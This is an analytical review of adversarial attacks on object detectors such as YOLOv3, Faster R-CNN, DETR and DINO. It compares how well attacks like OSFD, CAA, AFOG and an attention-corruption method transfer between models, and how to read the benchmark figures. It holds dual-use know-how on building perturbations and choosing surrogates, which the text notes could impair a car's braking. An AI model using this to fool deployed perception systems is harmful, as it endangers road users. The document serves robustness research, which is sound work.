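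In the EBAD paper, Cai and colleagues found the same pattern for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. They ran a plain PGD attack on the PSPNet model with a ResNet-50 backbone and measured accuracy by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. On a different model with the same backbone, the score fell from 79 to 5. On PSPNet with the larger ResNet-101 backbone, it fell from 78 only to 24.

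These results suggest that an attack transfers more easily to a new head than to a new backbone. It is unclear why OSFD transfers so well. If it exploits weaknesses specific to ResNet and similar convolutional networks, it should largely fail on a detector such as DINO, whose backbone is a large Swin transformer. But OSFD also relies on features being strong where there are objects, which should be true of transformers too. If this more general property explains the transfer, an attack computed on YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN should still seriously reduce DINO's accuracy.

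## Which attacks do the most damage, and how far do they transfer?

OSFD, which attacks backbone features, does the most damage overall in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. CAA matches it on the surrogates, but on other detectors OSFD does far more damage than any other attack. DINO is the only detector that keeps more than half of its score under every attack.

The table shows the relative drop in mAP, in percent. The 92.1 in the first row, for example, means that CAA lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 75.8 to 6.0. A dagger marks a detector that the attack used as a surrogate. CAA and EBAD ran at ε = 30, and EBAD's victim was YOLOv3.

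| Target | Backbone | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 92.1† | 74.5† | 91.3† | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0† |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 95.7† | 72.5† | 90.7 | 95.7† | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
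| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4† | 10.9 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

With white-box access, CAA and OSFD do almost equal damage. They reduce YOLOv3's score by 92.1 and 91.3 percent, respectively, and both reduce Faster R-CNN's by 95.7 percent. OSFD transfers better to detectors that neither attack was built on. On YOLOX, OSFD built on YOLOv3 lowers mAP to about 14, while CAA leaves it at about 78.

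Winter and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that CAA is stronger on its surrogates, but not their conclusion that EBAD transfers better. CAA does slightly more damage to FCOS and DETR, and EBAD does slightly more to Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO. Across these five detectors, CAA lowers mAP by 25.2 percent on average and EBAD by 25.3 percent. EBAD does less damage to every detector when its victim is Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv3. This includes Faster R-CNN itself (67.1 percent instead of 72.5), which is surprising because EBAD adjusts its attack to its victim.

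Most attacks hurt their own surrogate more than other detectors, but PhantomSponges lowers the mAP of its surrogate, YOLOv3, by 16 percent and that of FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOX by 17 to 19 percent. This even damage probably comes from a general loss of image quality rather than from the phantom objects the attack tries to create. A test with random noise of the same size could confirm this.

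### What each attack breaks

Attacks that lower mAP by the same amount can cause very different failures. The next table gives the relative drops in AP_loc (finding objects) and CSR (finding and correctly labelling them), calculated from the scores that Winter and colleagues report for the two detectors before adversarial training. Here, OSFD uses the detector under attack as its surrogate, and EBAD uses it as its victim.

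| Attack | YOLOv3, AP_loc | YOLOv3, CSR | Faster R-CNN, AP_loc | Faster R-CNN, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 30 | 52.1 | 67.8 | 59.7 | 80.7 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 19.5 | 51.0 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| OSFD | 93.5 | 70.2 | 97.5 | 72.9 |
| PhantomSponges (from YOLOv3) | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

EBAD mostly causes wrong labels, as intended. On YOLOv3, it lowers CSR by 51.0 percent but AP_loc by only 19.5 percent. CAA is also a mislabelling attack, yet it lowers AP_loc by more than half. Winter and colleagues attribute the drop in AP_loc to false detections that appear when CAA changes an object's context. CAA sometimes inserts phantom objects, which is consistent with their explanation.

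OSFD lowers AP_loc almost to zero. It is therefore much more dangerous than CAA for a car that brakes for any obstacle, whatever its label, even though the two attacks have the same effect on mAP. Either attack would badly impair a system that has to tell a pedestrian from a road sign.

The type of failure also carries over to other detectors. OSFD perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN reduce YOLOv3's AP_loc by 70 percent and its CSR by 43 percent. Perturbations computed on YOLOv3 reduce Faster R-CNN's AP_loc by 95 percent and its CSR by 66 percent. In both cases the target, like the surrogate, fails mainly at placing confident boxes on objects.

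Winter and colleagues write that OSFD from YOLOv3 lowers AP_loc by more than 90 percent on every detector except DINO. The figures above confirm this for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. However, in the first version of the paper, the table of AP_loc and CSR drops has identical rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN. Their mAP drops differ so much that they are very unlikely to match in every other score, so this is almost certainly a copying error. Neither row is reliable enough to support a conclusion until a corrected version appears.

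### Damage and visibility

OSFD does the most damage, but not by changing the image more than the other attacks do. The table below lists each attack's damage and its visibility, measured by average LPIPS. The last column shows the average drop on the four detectors never used as surrogates.

| Attack | LPIPS | Drop on YOLOv3 (%) | Drop on FCOS, DETR, YOLOX and DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 0.11 | 71 | not reported |
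| CAA, ε = 10 | 0.13 | 84 | 12 |
| OSFD from YOLOv3 | 0.20 | 91 | 73 |
| PhantomSponges | 0.23 | 16 | 15 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 0.31 | 92 | 28 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 0.40 | 75 | 27 |

On unseen detectors, OSFD does more than twice as much damage as CAA or EBAD at ε = 30, and its changes to the image are less visible. If the attacker can inspect YOLOv3, CAA at ε = 10 is a reasonable alternative, because it does nearly as much damage to that detector as OSFD and is less visible.

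A larger perturbation budget increases the damage proportionally more on unseen detectors than on the surrogate. Raising CAA's ε from 10 to 30 increases the drop on the surrogate, YOLOv3, only from 84 to 92 percent, because little performance was left to lose. The drop rises from 24 to 55 percent on DETR and from 4 to 11 percent on YOLOX. A small perturbation may be just large enough to fool the surrogate, while other detectors need a larger one in the same direction.

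EBAD gains little from a larger budget on its own surrogates. Raising ε from 10 to 30 to 50 lowers YOLOv3's mAP from 22.0 to 19.3 to 18.1, while LPIPS rises from 0.11 to 0.62. EBAD stops once its victim makes the desired mistake, which probably happens at ε = 10 for most images. A larger budget might still help EBAD transfer to other detectors, as it does for CAA, but Winter and colleagues report EBAD's transfer only at ε = 30.

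OSFD's results on other detectors all use its default budget, so they are not an upper limit, and a larger budget might do much more damage to DINO. The benchmark does not report how visible the perturbations are for OSFD from Mask R-CNN, the version that hurts DINO most.

### Is there a gap between convolutional and transformer detectors?

Winter and colleagues claim, as a main finding, that attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Three of their seven detectors contain a transformer in the head, the backbone or both, but attacks transfer poorly to only one of the three.

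A transformer head gives no visible protection in this benchmark. DETR has a transformer head on a convolutional ResNet-50, and OSFD lowers its mAP by 89 to 93 percent, about as much as it does for the convolutional detectors. CAA and EBAD hurt DETR more than they hurt FCOS, which has the same type of backbone but no transformer.

Mask R-CNN has the opposite combination, an older head on a Swin transformer. CAA and EBAD lower its score by only 16 and 17 percent, but the fully convolutional YOLOX resists them slightly better. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 lowers both detectors' scores by about 85 percent. When OSFD is computed on Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN's score drops by 78 percent and YOLOX's by 70 percent.

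The results for attacks crafted on a transformer are also hard to explain by a simple gap between convolutional networks and transformers. OSFD crafted on the Swin-based Mask R-CNN lowers the scores of the four detectors with a ResNet-50 or CSPNet backbone by 76 to 90 percent, and YOLOv3's by 67 percent. It lowers DINO's by only 40 percent, although DINO also has a Swin backbone. If that gap were the main barrier to transfer, DINO's score should have fallen more than those of the convolutional detectors.

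Only the DINO results therefore support the claim, and "fail to transfer" is too strong a description of OSFD, which lowers DINO's mAP by 40 percent, from 89.6 to about 54. That is well below YOLOv3's mAP on clean images. The description is accurate for CAA, EBAD and PhantomSponges, which each lower DINO's mAP by less than 5 percent.

Random noise might cause drops that small. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on transformer-based detectors, included random noise as a control. Random changes of up to 8 per pixel value lowered the score of DINO with a Swin-L backbone on COCO from 56.8 to 56.2, or by about 1 percent. DETR lost about 5 percent. EBAD lowered DINO's score by 4.5 percent, more than the faint noise did, but it was allowed changes of up to 30. CAA at ε = 10 lowered DINO's score by only 0.7 percent, a drop that random noise could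 easily cause.

Jayasundara and colleagues also list results for older attacks that use a surrogate, taken from an earlier paper on attacking transformers. Five of these attacks, including DAG and UEA, have scores for both DETR with a ResNet-50 and DINO with a Swin-L. DETR lost 32 to 70 percent of its score, and DINO lost 11 to 26 percent. They describe DETR as "largely intact" under surrogate attacks, which is too generous because it lost at least a third of its score in most cases. Both detectors have transformer heads, so the head alone cannot explain why DINO lost so much less.

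DINO differs from the other detectors in the benchmark in several ways that could each contribute to its resistance. It uses transformers in both its backbone and its head, its backbone is much larger than Mask R-CNN's, its head is more refined than DETR's, and it has the highest clean score.

A detector's clean accuracy might partly explain how much damage a transferred attack does, but something else must matter too. When OSFD is computed on YOLOv3, the damage to the other six detectors falls at every step as clean mAP rises, from 92.6 percent for FCOS (78.9 mAP) to 27.3 percent for DINO (89.6 mAP). Perhaps a more accurate detector relies on more varied evidence for each object, so an attacker has to disturb more of it. But YOLOX scores only 2 points lower than DINO on clean images and loses three times as much of its score. The pattern also fails when Faster R-CNN is the surrogate, because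 YOLOv3 has the lowest clean score and still loses less than FCOS, DETR or Mask R-CNN.

### Backbone or head?

The benchmark allows a fairly direct comparison of how the backbone and the head affect transfer, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. FCOS and DETR share its type of backbone but have very different heads, while Mask R-CNN has nearly the same head but a different backbone.

| Target | Shares with Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | CAA |
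|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | backbone | 96.7 | 41.2 |
| DETR | backbone | 93.4 | 54.7 |
| Mask R-CNN | most of the head | 77.6 | 15.8 |

Both attacks do more damage when the backbone stays the same. This is expected for OSFD, which does not use the head. CAA attacks the outputs of the whole detector, yet it still transfers about three times as well to a new head as to a new backbone. CAA used YOLOv3 as a second surrogate, but none of the three targets shares YOLOv3's backbone.

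OSFD's three surrogates show the same pattern. Each target suffers most from the surrogate with the most similar backbone:

- FCOS and DETR suffer most from Faster R-CNN, which also has a ResNet-50.
- YOLOX suffers most from YOLOv3, whose Darknet is a forerunner of YOLOX's backbone.
- DINO suffers most from Mask R-CNN, which also has a Swin transformer.

If the most damaging of the three surrogates were random for each target, all four targets would match this way only about once in 80 times. Winter and colleagues say that OSFD transfers best from YOLOv3 to every detector except DINO, but their figures for FCOS and DETR contradict this.

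The advantage of a similar backbone looks small for FCOS, whose mAP drops by 96.7 percent under attacks transferred from Faster R-CNN and 92.6 percent under those from YOLOv3. This is partly because both attacks bring the mAP close to zero. The mAP that remains is still more than twice as high with YOLOv3 as the source (5.8) as with Faster R-CNN (2.6).

Li and colleagues separated the effects of backbone and head. They combined three heads with two backbones to make six detectors, and tested perturbations from each detector on all six. The heads were those of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a relative of DETR. The backbones were ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size. All six detectors had gone through adversarial training, and the attack could change each pixel value by at most 4.

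The table shows results for one target, DN-DETR with a ResNet-50. Its AP at the 0.5 threshold was 49.1 on clean COCO images. A lower AP under attack means a stronger attack.

| Head of the surrogate | Surrogate with ResNet-50 | Surrogate with ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| FCOS | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| DN-DETR | 27.7 (the target itself) | 35.3 |

Perturbations from a surrogate with the target's backbone but a different head reduce the target's score to about 34 points, compared with 35.3 for a surrogate with the same head but a different backbone. As Li and colleagues conclude, perturbations transfer more easily between heads than between backbones, but the difference here is little more than a point. The difference is larger for Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, which scores 55.4 on clean images. Perturbations from FCOS with the same backbone reduce its score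 to 36.3, while those from Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 reduce it only to 41.0.

This design avoids the main problem with the benchmark's comparisons. Each row keeps the target fixed, so the target's accuracy or size cannot explain why one surrogate works better than another. The backbone's size is also unlikely to explain its importance, because DN-DETR's ResNet-50 backbone has about 23 million parameters and its head has about 20 million.

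Li and colleagues suggest that perturbations grow as they pass through a network's layers, so early ones matter most. In an ordinary detector, a small disturbance of the backbone could then become large by the time it reaches any head. This growth would also explain why attacks on the output transfer between detectors with a common backbone.

Both backbones in the experiment are convolutional, so it does not measure transfer from a ResNet to a transformer such as Swin. Adversarial training also makes all the detectors less sensitive to small changes, which probably reduces the differences between surrogates. Detectors without that training could show a wider gap, as those in the benchmark do.

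### Shared design or shared weights?

Detectors that share a backbone architecture usually have similar backbone weights too. Li and colleagues initialized the backbones of their three ResNet-50 detectors with the same publicly available, adversarially trained weights, then trained them at a tenth of the normal learning rate to preserve their robustness. The three backbones must therefore have kept fairly similar weights, and an attack could exploit either this similarity or the shared architecture.

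TOG was computed on the first YOLOv3 in the table and failed on the second, which is some evidence that a shared design alone is not enough for an attack to transfer. The full results from Winter and colleagues show the same failure for every version of TOG, including the two that make the detector mislabel objects, either as the second most likely class or as the least likely one.

| TOG version | mAP on the first YOLOv3 | mAP on the second YOLOv3 |
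|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Untargeted | 1.9 | 59.5 |
| Vanishing | 17.2 | 66.9 |
| Fabrication | 37.1 | 68.2 |
| Mislabelling, second most likely | 20.5 | 70.2 |
| Mislabelling, least likely | 16.4 | 69.7 |

The untargeted version lowers the score by 98 percent on the first model and by 22 percent on the second. The other four versions lower it by 53 to 79 percent on the first model and by 7 to 12 percent on the second.

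Yet TOG transferred well from VFNet to DETR in tests by Ding and colleagues. Both detectors use a ResNet-50 backbone, which probably started from the same or similar weights, pre-trained on image classification. That would fit the idea that shared weights matter more than a shared architecture. But Ding and colleagues also added random resizing and momentum to TOG, both of which help transfer, so the two results are not directly comparable. A better test would be to train the same backbone from several random starting points and measure how well attacks transfer between the copies.

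TOG's weakness also reflects researchers' priorities in 2020, when Chow and colleagues introduced it. According to Winter and colleagues, the main aim at the time was to defeat a detector that the attacker could inspect, and the TOG paper examined transfer only qualitatively. Other researchers were already looking for something that detectors have in common. RAD, also from 2020, attacks relevance maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction. LGP, from 2023, concentrates the perturbation on the areas around objects. The LGP paper tests it on two-stage, one-stage and transformer-based detectors, including some for aerial photographs. OSFD continues this line of work by attacking features directly.

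Architectural similarity alone cannot explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions, while attacks often transfer better in one. OSFD from YOLOv3 lowers Faster R-CNN's score by 91 percent, but OSFD from Faster R-CNN lowers YOLOv3's by only 70 percent. Between YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, the drops are 86 percent in one direction and 67 percent in the other. Some detectors seem to be better surrogates, or harder targets, than one would expect from their architecture.

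### Evidence from newer attacks

Work published since mid-2025 mostly confirms that attacks transfer best between detectors in the same family, but few of these studies change one part of a detector at a time.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested an attack that makes models report objects that do not exist. The attack transferred between Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN when both had a ResNet-50, but not in either direction between Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 and Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a Swin-T. The change from a convolutional network to a transformer may not explain this failure, because Mask2Former also has a different head. In the benchmark, the OSFD attack transferred from Faster R-CNN to a Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T and lowered that model's score by 78 percent, so the failure may have more to do with the attack than with the architectures.

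How well patch attacks transfer varies widely even among convolutional detectors. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a physical attack whose goal the attacker can switch. In one scenario, a patch computed on YOLOv3 succeeded 50 percent of the time on YOLOv5 but 26 percent on EfficientDet, which is also convolutional.

*AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. Patches computed on YOLO detectors transferred better to D-DETR, a transformer-based detector (16 to 62 percent success), than to Faster R-CNN (4 to 30 percent). Patches computed on D-DETR succeeded on YOLO detectors about 74 percent of the time. *AdvSerial* attributes the weak transfer between families to differences in heads and training objectives. But these detectors can also differ in their backbones, so the results do not show which part is responsible.

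Image classifiers show a similar imbalance. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that attacks transferred much more easily from the transformer ViT-B/16 to the convolutional Inception-v3 than in the reverse direction. This agrees with the broad damage that OSFD does when the Swin-based Mask R-CNN is the surrogate. If this holds for detectors in general, an attacker who does not know the target would do better to use a transformer as the surrogate. OSFD supports this only weakly, because its average drop on the four detectors that were never surrogates is nearly the same from Mask R-CNN (74 percent) as from YOLOv3 (73 percent).

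*Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made for convolutional detectors also fool transformer classifiers. It leaves a comparison with harmless patches and random noise to future work, so some of the errors could come from covering part of the image.

Jayasundara and colleagues provide the most useful new evidence on DINO because they tested it with a ResNet-50 instead of a Swin-L. They computed perturbations on DETR with a ResNet-50, tested them on this version of DINO, and did the reverse. They used their own attack, which disturbs the attention weights in the transformer's encoder (the layers that relate different parts of the image to one another), and AFOG, an earlier attack on transformer-based detectors. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8.

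| Direction | Clean score of the target | After AFOG | After the attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 49.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| DINO to DETR | 42.1 | 13.2 | 12.4 |

With a ResNet-50 backbone, DINO loses 64 percent of its score to AFOG and 75 percent to the attention attack, even though the attacker never inspects the model. With a Swin-L backbone, it never lost more than 40 percent in the benchmark. The scores are not on the same scale, since the ResNet-50 results are COCO averages over several overlap thresholds and the benchmark uses VOC images with a single threshold. Still, the difference is large, and it suggests that DINO's head offers little protection by itself.

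DETR and DINO share a ResNet-50 here, but that does not prove that the backbone is responsible for the damage. Their heads are also related, and the attention attack targets a component that both heads contain, so the similar heads might account for some of the damage. Jayasundara and colleagues cite an evaluation by Nazeri and colleagues in which attacks transferred easily among relatives of DETR and much less well to Faster R-CNN.

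Attacking both versions of DINO with OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 but no transformer in its head, would separate these explanations. If DINO with a ResNet-50 lost around 90 percent of its score, as DETR does, the protection would have to come from the Swin-L or the way it was trained. If it lost only 15 percent, as the Swin-L version did, the protection would come from the head. Testing Faster R-CNN with a Swin-L could show whether the large backbone also protects an older head.

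The results so far suggest that an attack could be made stronger by varying the backbones of its surrogates. Li and colleagues expect this to help more than varying the heads, which is mainly what earlier attacks with several surrogates did. In the benchmark, CAA and EBAD combined a ResNet-50 with a Darknet, both convolutional, and OSFD used one backbone at a time. None of the attacks combined a convolutional surrogate with a transformer, or used a surrogate as large as DINO's Swin-L.

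## Are transformer-based detectors robust, or only hard to attack from other models?

In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, DINO lost far less of its score than any other detector, but nobody computed an attack on DINO itself. A detector can resist perturbations computed on other models and still fail completely when the attacker can use the detector's own gradients. Two recent studies directly attacked a total of twelve transformer-based detectors that had no adversarial training, and every one lost at least 93 percent of its score to at least one attack.

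### Standard attacks with full access

Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked four versions of DETR, two with a ResNet-50 backbone and two with the deeper ResNet-101. One version in each pair produces a finer feature grid. Most of the attacks came from image classification and targeted only the class labels. One of these, C&W, has no fixed limit on the perturbation and instead searches for a small one that causes a wrong label.

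The table shows the basic ResNet-50 version's scores on COCO and on KITTI, a dataset of driving photographs. These scores, like those in most of the studies below, are averages over several overlap thresholds, so they are lower than the benchmark's.

| Attack | Steps | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| PGD | 10 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
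| C&W | 200 | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| The researchers' own attack | 200 | 8.4 | 7.5 |

The single-step attack left DETR with 70 percent of its COCO score, even though it could change each pixel value by up to about 13. PGD left only 23 percent with a smaller limit of 10. Testing with the single-step attack alone would therefore have made DETR look fairly robust.

The researchers' own attack extends the C&W attack to the predicted boxes. DETR's decoder, which produces the boxes, refines its predictions over several layers, and the attack raises the box losses at every layer. Of the attacks tested, it did the most damage on COCO, but it did less than PGD on KITTI.

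### AFOG: learning where to put the perturbation

AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient) is a version of PGD that also learns which parts of an image are most sensitive. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, designed it to work on any detector, whether or not it contains a transformer. The adversarial image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \Pi(x + M \odot P)$$

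where $P$ is the perturbation, $M$ is a map with one multiplier for each value in $P$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two value by value. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the result within the budget, as in PGD. The attacker starts with random values in $P$ and with every multiplier at 1, then repeats two updates:

$$M \leftarrow M + \alpha_M \, \text{norm}(\nabla_M L), \qquad P \leftarrow P + \alpha_P \, \text{sign}(\nabla_P L)$$

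The loss $L$ measures how far the detector's boxes and labels have moved from its predictions on the clean image, so the attack needs no annotations. Where $P$ is 4, a multiplier of 1.5 changes the pixel value by 6, and a multiplier of 0.5 changes it by 2. Where $P$ is 6, a multiplier of 1.5 would give a change of 9, but the projection reduces this to the limit of 8.

On DETR, AFOG altered 97 percent of the pixels, by more than half the limit on average, so it does not confine its changes to a few sensitive places. Most of its strength evidently comes from ordinary gradient steps, since the map adds fairly little. Adding the map improved the attack's result by 15 percent on average. The largest improvement was 31 percent, on a detector called InternImage. AFOG lowered InternImage's score from 56.9 to 7.3, so the version without the map must have lowered it to roughly 10.

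Yahn and colleagues also built a vanishing version, which pushes the detector towards reporting no objects, and a fabrication version, which treats even the detector's least confident boxes as real objects to raise their scores. All three versions used ten steps and a limit of 8.

### The attack on encoder attention

In DETR's encoder, attention weights determine how much each position in the feature grid draws from the others. Jayasundara and colleagues published an attack in August 2026 that tries to corrupt these weights directly, using an objective with no detection loss.

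The encoder first computes a raw score for every pair of positions and then converts each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. This conversion, called softmax, makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. The attacker runs the detector on the clean image and selects the positions inside the boxes it finds. For each selected position $t$, the attacker chooses a set of false scores $Z^{\star}_{t}$ and looks for the perturbation that brings the real scores closest to them:

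$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|\, S} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \big( Z_{ts}(x + \delta) - Z^{\star}_{ts} \big)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of selected positions and $S$ is the number of positions in the grid. The encoder computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, and the full objective averages over them.

Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of false scores. Suppose a position has raw scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for four positions, which give weights of 83, 11, 4 and 2 percent. The table shows the weights each kind of attack would aim for, followed by how two real detectors scored after the attack.

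| False scores | Desired weights (%) | DETR, ResNet-50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 83, 11, 4, 2 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Dispersion: all equal | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking: order reversed | 1, 9, 24, 66 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression: highest score moved to the least important position | 2, 2, 2, 95 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation: scores shuffled | for example 4, 83, 2, 11 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

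Targeting the raw scores works better than targeting the final weights, because the softmax weakens the gradients that reach the image. When the researchers targeted the final weights, dispersion left DETR with a score of 7.96. The last of DETR's six encoder layers was the best single target, and attacking all six together was no better.

DINO instead uses deformable attention, in which each position reads from only a few points that the network selects. Those points still have weights, so the same attack applies. Older attacks on attention used a visible patch to draw attention from all positions, which does not work when each position reads from different points.

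### How far the scores fall

The next table combines results from both studies, which used ten steps and a limit of 8. The attention attack uses dispersion throughout.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| AlignDETR | ResNet-50 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | not tested |
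| DINO | ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| DINO | EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| DETA | Swin-L | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | not tested |

DINO with a Swin-L backbone loses less than 5 percent of its score to most transferred attacks, but it loses 87 percent to AFOG and 96 percent to AFOG's vanishing version. Its resistance to transferred attacks therefore does not come from a general insensitivity to small changes in the image.

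Testing with only one attack can easily make a detector look more robust than it is. DETA, a relative of DETR that brings back non-maximum suppression, keeps 41 percent of its score under the basic version of AFOG, more than any other detector in the study, but only 6 percent under the vanishing version. AlignDETR follows the same pattern. Neither detector is robust; they keep more of their score under the basic attack because its objective works poorly on them.

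Larger detectors are not much more robust either. The detector with the largest backbone, EVA, has more than a billion parameters, and the vanishing attack still lowers its score by 93 percent. A larger model mainly makes the attack slower. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, AFOG took 1.5 seconds per image for DETR, 7 for DINO with Swin-L and 54 for EVA.

Convolutional detectors do about as badly. On VOC images, AFOG lowered YOLOv3 from 83.4 to 2.3 and Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 2.4. These relative drops of 96 to 97 percent are slightly larger than DETR's, but DETR was tested on a different dataset and the gap is too small to show that transformers are more robust.

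### Is attention the weak point?

Jayasundara and colleagues argue that attention itself is the weak point, because four very different kinds of corruption all ruin detection while random noise of the same size has little effect. Their results for DETR support this best. Under the attention attack, DETR scores about a quarter of what it scores under AFOG with the same perturbation budget and number of steps.

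The case is weaker for DINO. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack only with the basic version of AFOG, and AFOG's vanishing version does more damage than dispersion on all six DINO detectors they tested. Re-ranking beats the vanishing version on Swin-L, with a score of 1.4 against 2.4, but Swin-L is the only one of the six for which they report it. An attacker can therefore do about as much damage to DINO through its ordinary outputs as through its attention.

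The attack's success also does not show that attention is the weak point. The perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, and the raw attention scores depend on the backbone's features. To push those scores towards false values, the attack must distort the features, which might be enough to ruin detection by itself. A simple check would be to run the attacked image through the detector using the attention weights from the clean image. Detection would recover if attention were the weak point, but not if the damage came from the features.

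### Resizing and the conditions of a direct attack

These near-zero scores also depend on the attacker controlling the exact pixels that enter the network. Detectors usually resize a photograph before processing it. An attacker who perturbs the resized copy and feeds it straight to the network gets the full effect. If the attacker instead returns the image to its original dimensions and saves it, the detector resizes it again, which blends neighbouring pixels and can weaken the perturbation.

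Suppose resizing averages four neighbouring values into one. If the attack changed them by +8, −8, +8 and −8, the average change is zero. If it changed all four by +8, the average change is still +8. Resizing therefore removes fine patterns but preserves coarse ones. Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their benchmark because resizing undid most of its effect, so its perturbations probably rely on fine patterns.

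This doesn't make transformers robust, because an attacker who knows about the resizing can include it in the gradient calculation. OSFD does something similar by transforming the image at random during the attack. But a white-box score near zero does not predict what happens with an ordinary image file. Neither Yahn and colleagues nor Jayasundara and colleagues report how their attacks perform after resizing, so we don't know how much of the damage in the table would remain. Future papers should report both the image size used for the attack and the size used for scoring.

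### DetecBench: a slight edge for transformer backbones

The broadest white-box comparison comes from *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 61 detectors from the MMDetection library. Its detection half, DetecBench, uses only two generic attacks, PGD and the closely related basic iterative method (BIM). Both work on every architecture without modification. The benchmark summarises each detector by its worst result:

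$$\text{ReM} = \min\big(\text{mAP}_{\text{BIM}},\; \text{mAP}_{\text{PGD}}\big)$$

A detector that scores 12 under BIM and 9 under PGD therefore has a "reliability measure" of 9. On COCO, detectors with transformer backbones did only slightly better on this measure than those with convolutional backbones. A few detectors, including DINO, stood out, but only with large backbones, some of which were convolutional, such as ResNet-101. Across all detectors, size was only moderately related to reliability.

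Even the slight edge of transformer backbones may partly reflect their marginally higher clean scores in the benchmark, because the robustness measure does not divide by the clean score. A detector that falls from 60 to 6 looks better than one that falls from 50 to 5, although both lose 90 percent.

Taking the worst result is a sensible precaution, but it only shows how a detector performs against the strongest attack in the set. PGD and BIM take almost the same steps and differ mainly in their starting point. DETA's results under the two versions of AFOG show how much a different attack objective can change the outcome. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* acknowledges that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection and describes plans to add dedicated attacks.

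The benchmark found a much clearer difference for ordinary image damage such as blur, noise and snow, which transformer backbones handled considerably better than most convolutional ones. The convolutional ConvNeXt-B came close to the transformers, but DINO with a ResNet-50 did very poorly. This could matter for transfer, because a perturbation that does not fit a detector's particular weaknesses may act on it much like ordinary noise, and a backbone that tolerates noise would then lose little accuracy. DetecBench did not test transferred attacks, so this link is only a guess.

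### Transfer within the DETR family

Nazeri and colleagues also tested perturbations from each version of DETR on the other three and on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. They report a transfer rate, which divides the points that the target loses by the points that the surrogate loses:

$$TR = \frac{\text{AP}^{\text{target}}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}^{\text{target}}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AP}^{\text{surrogate}}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}^{\text{surrogate}}_{\text{attacked}}}$$

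With PGD on COCO, transfer rates within the DETR family ranged from 94 to 109 percent, so an attack on one version was about as damaging to the others. The transfer rate from DETR with a ResNet-50 to Faster R-CNN was only 55 percent.

Transfer rates can favour weak attacks, because they measure the target model's drop in score as a share of the source model's drop. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the single-step attack transfers best to Faster R-CNN, with a rate of 67 percent. But DETR loses only 12.7 points under this attack, so Faster R-CNN loses about 8.5. Under PGD, DETR loses 32.5 points and the transfer rate is 55 percent, so Faster R-CNN loses about 17.8. PGD is therefore the better choice for attacking Faster R-CNN, despite its lower transfer rate.

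The rate also ignores the target's clean score. On KITTI, the rate from DETR to Faster R-CNN under PGD was 78 percent, even though Faster R-CNN lost only 47 percent of its clean score, or about 26 points from 55.3. DETR with a ResNet-101 lost 87 percent on the same images. The gap between the two families is therefore about as clear on KITTI as on COCO.

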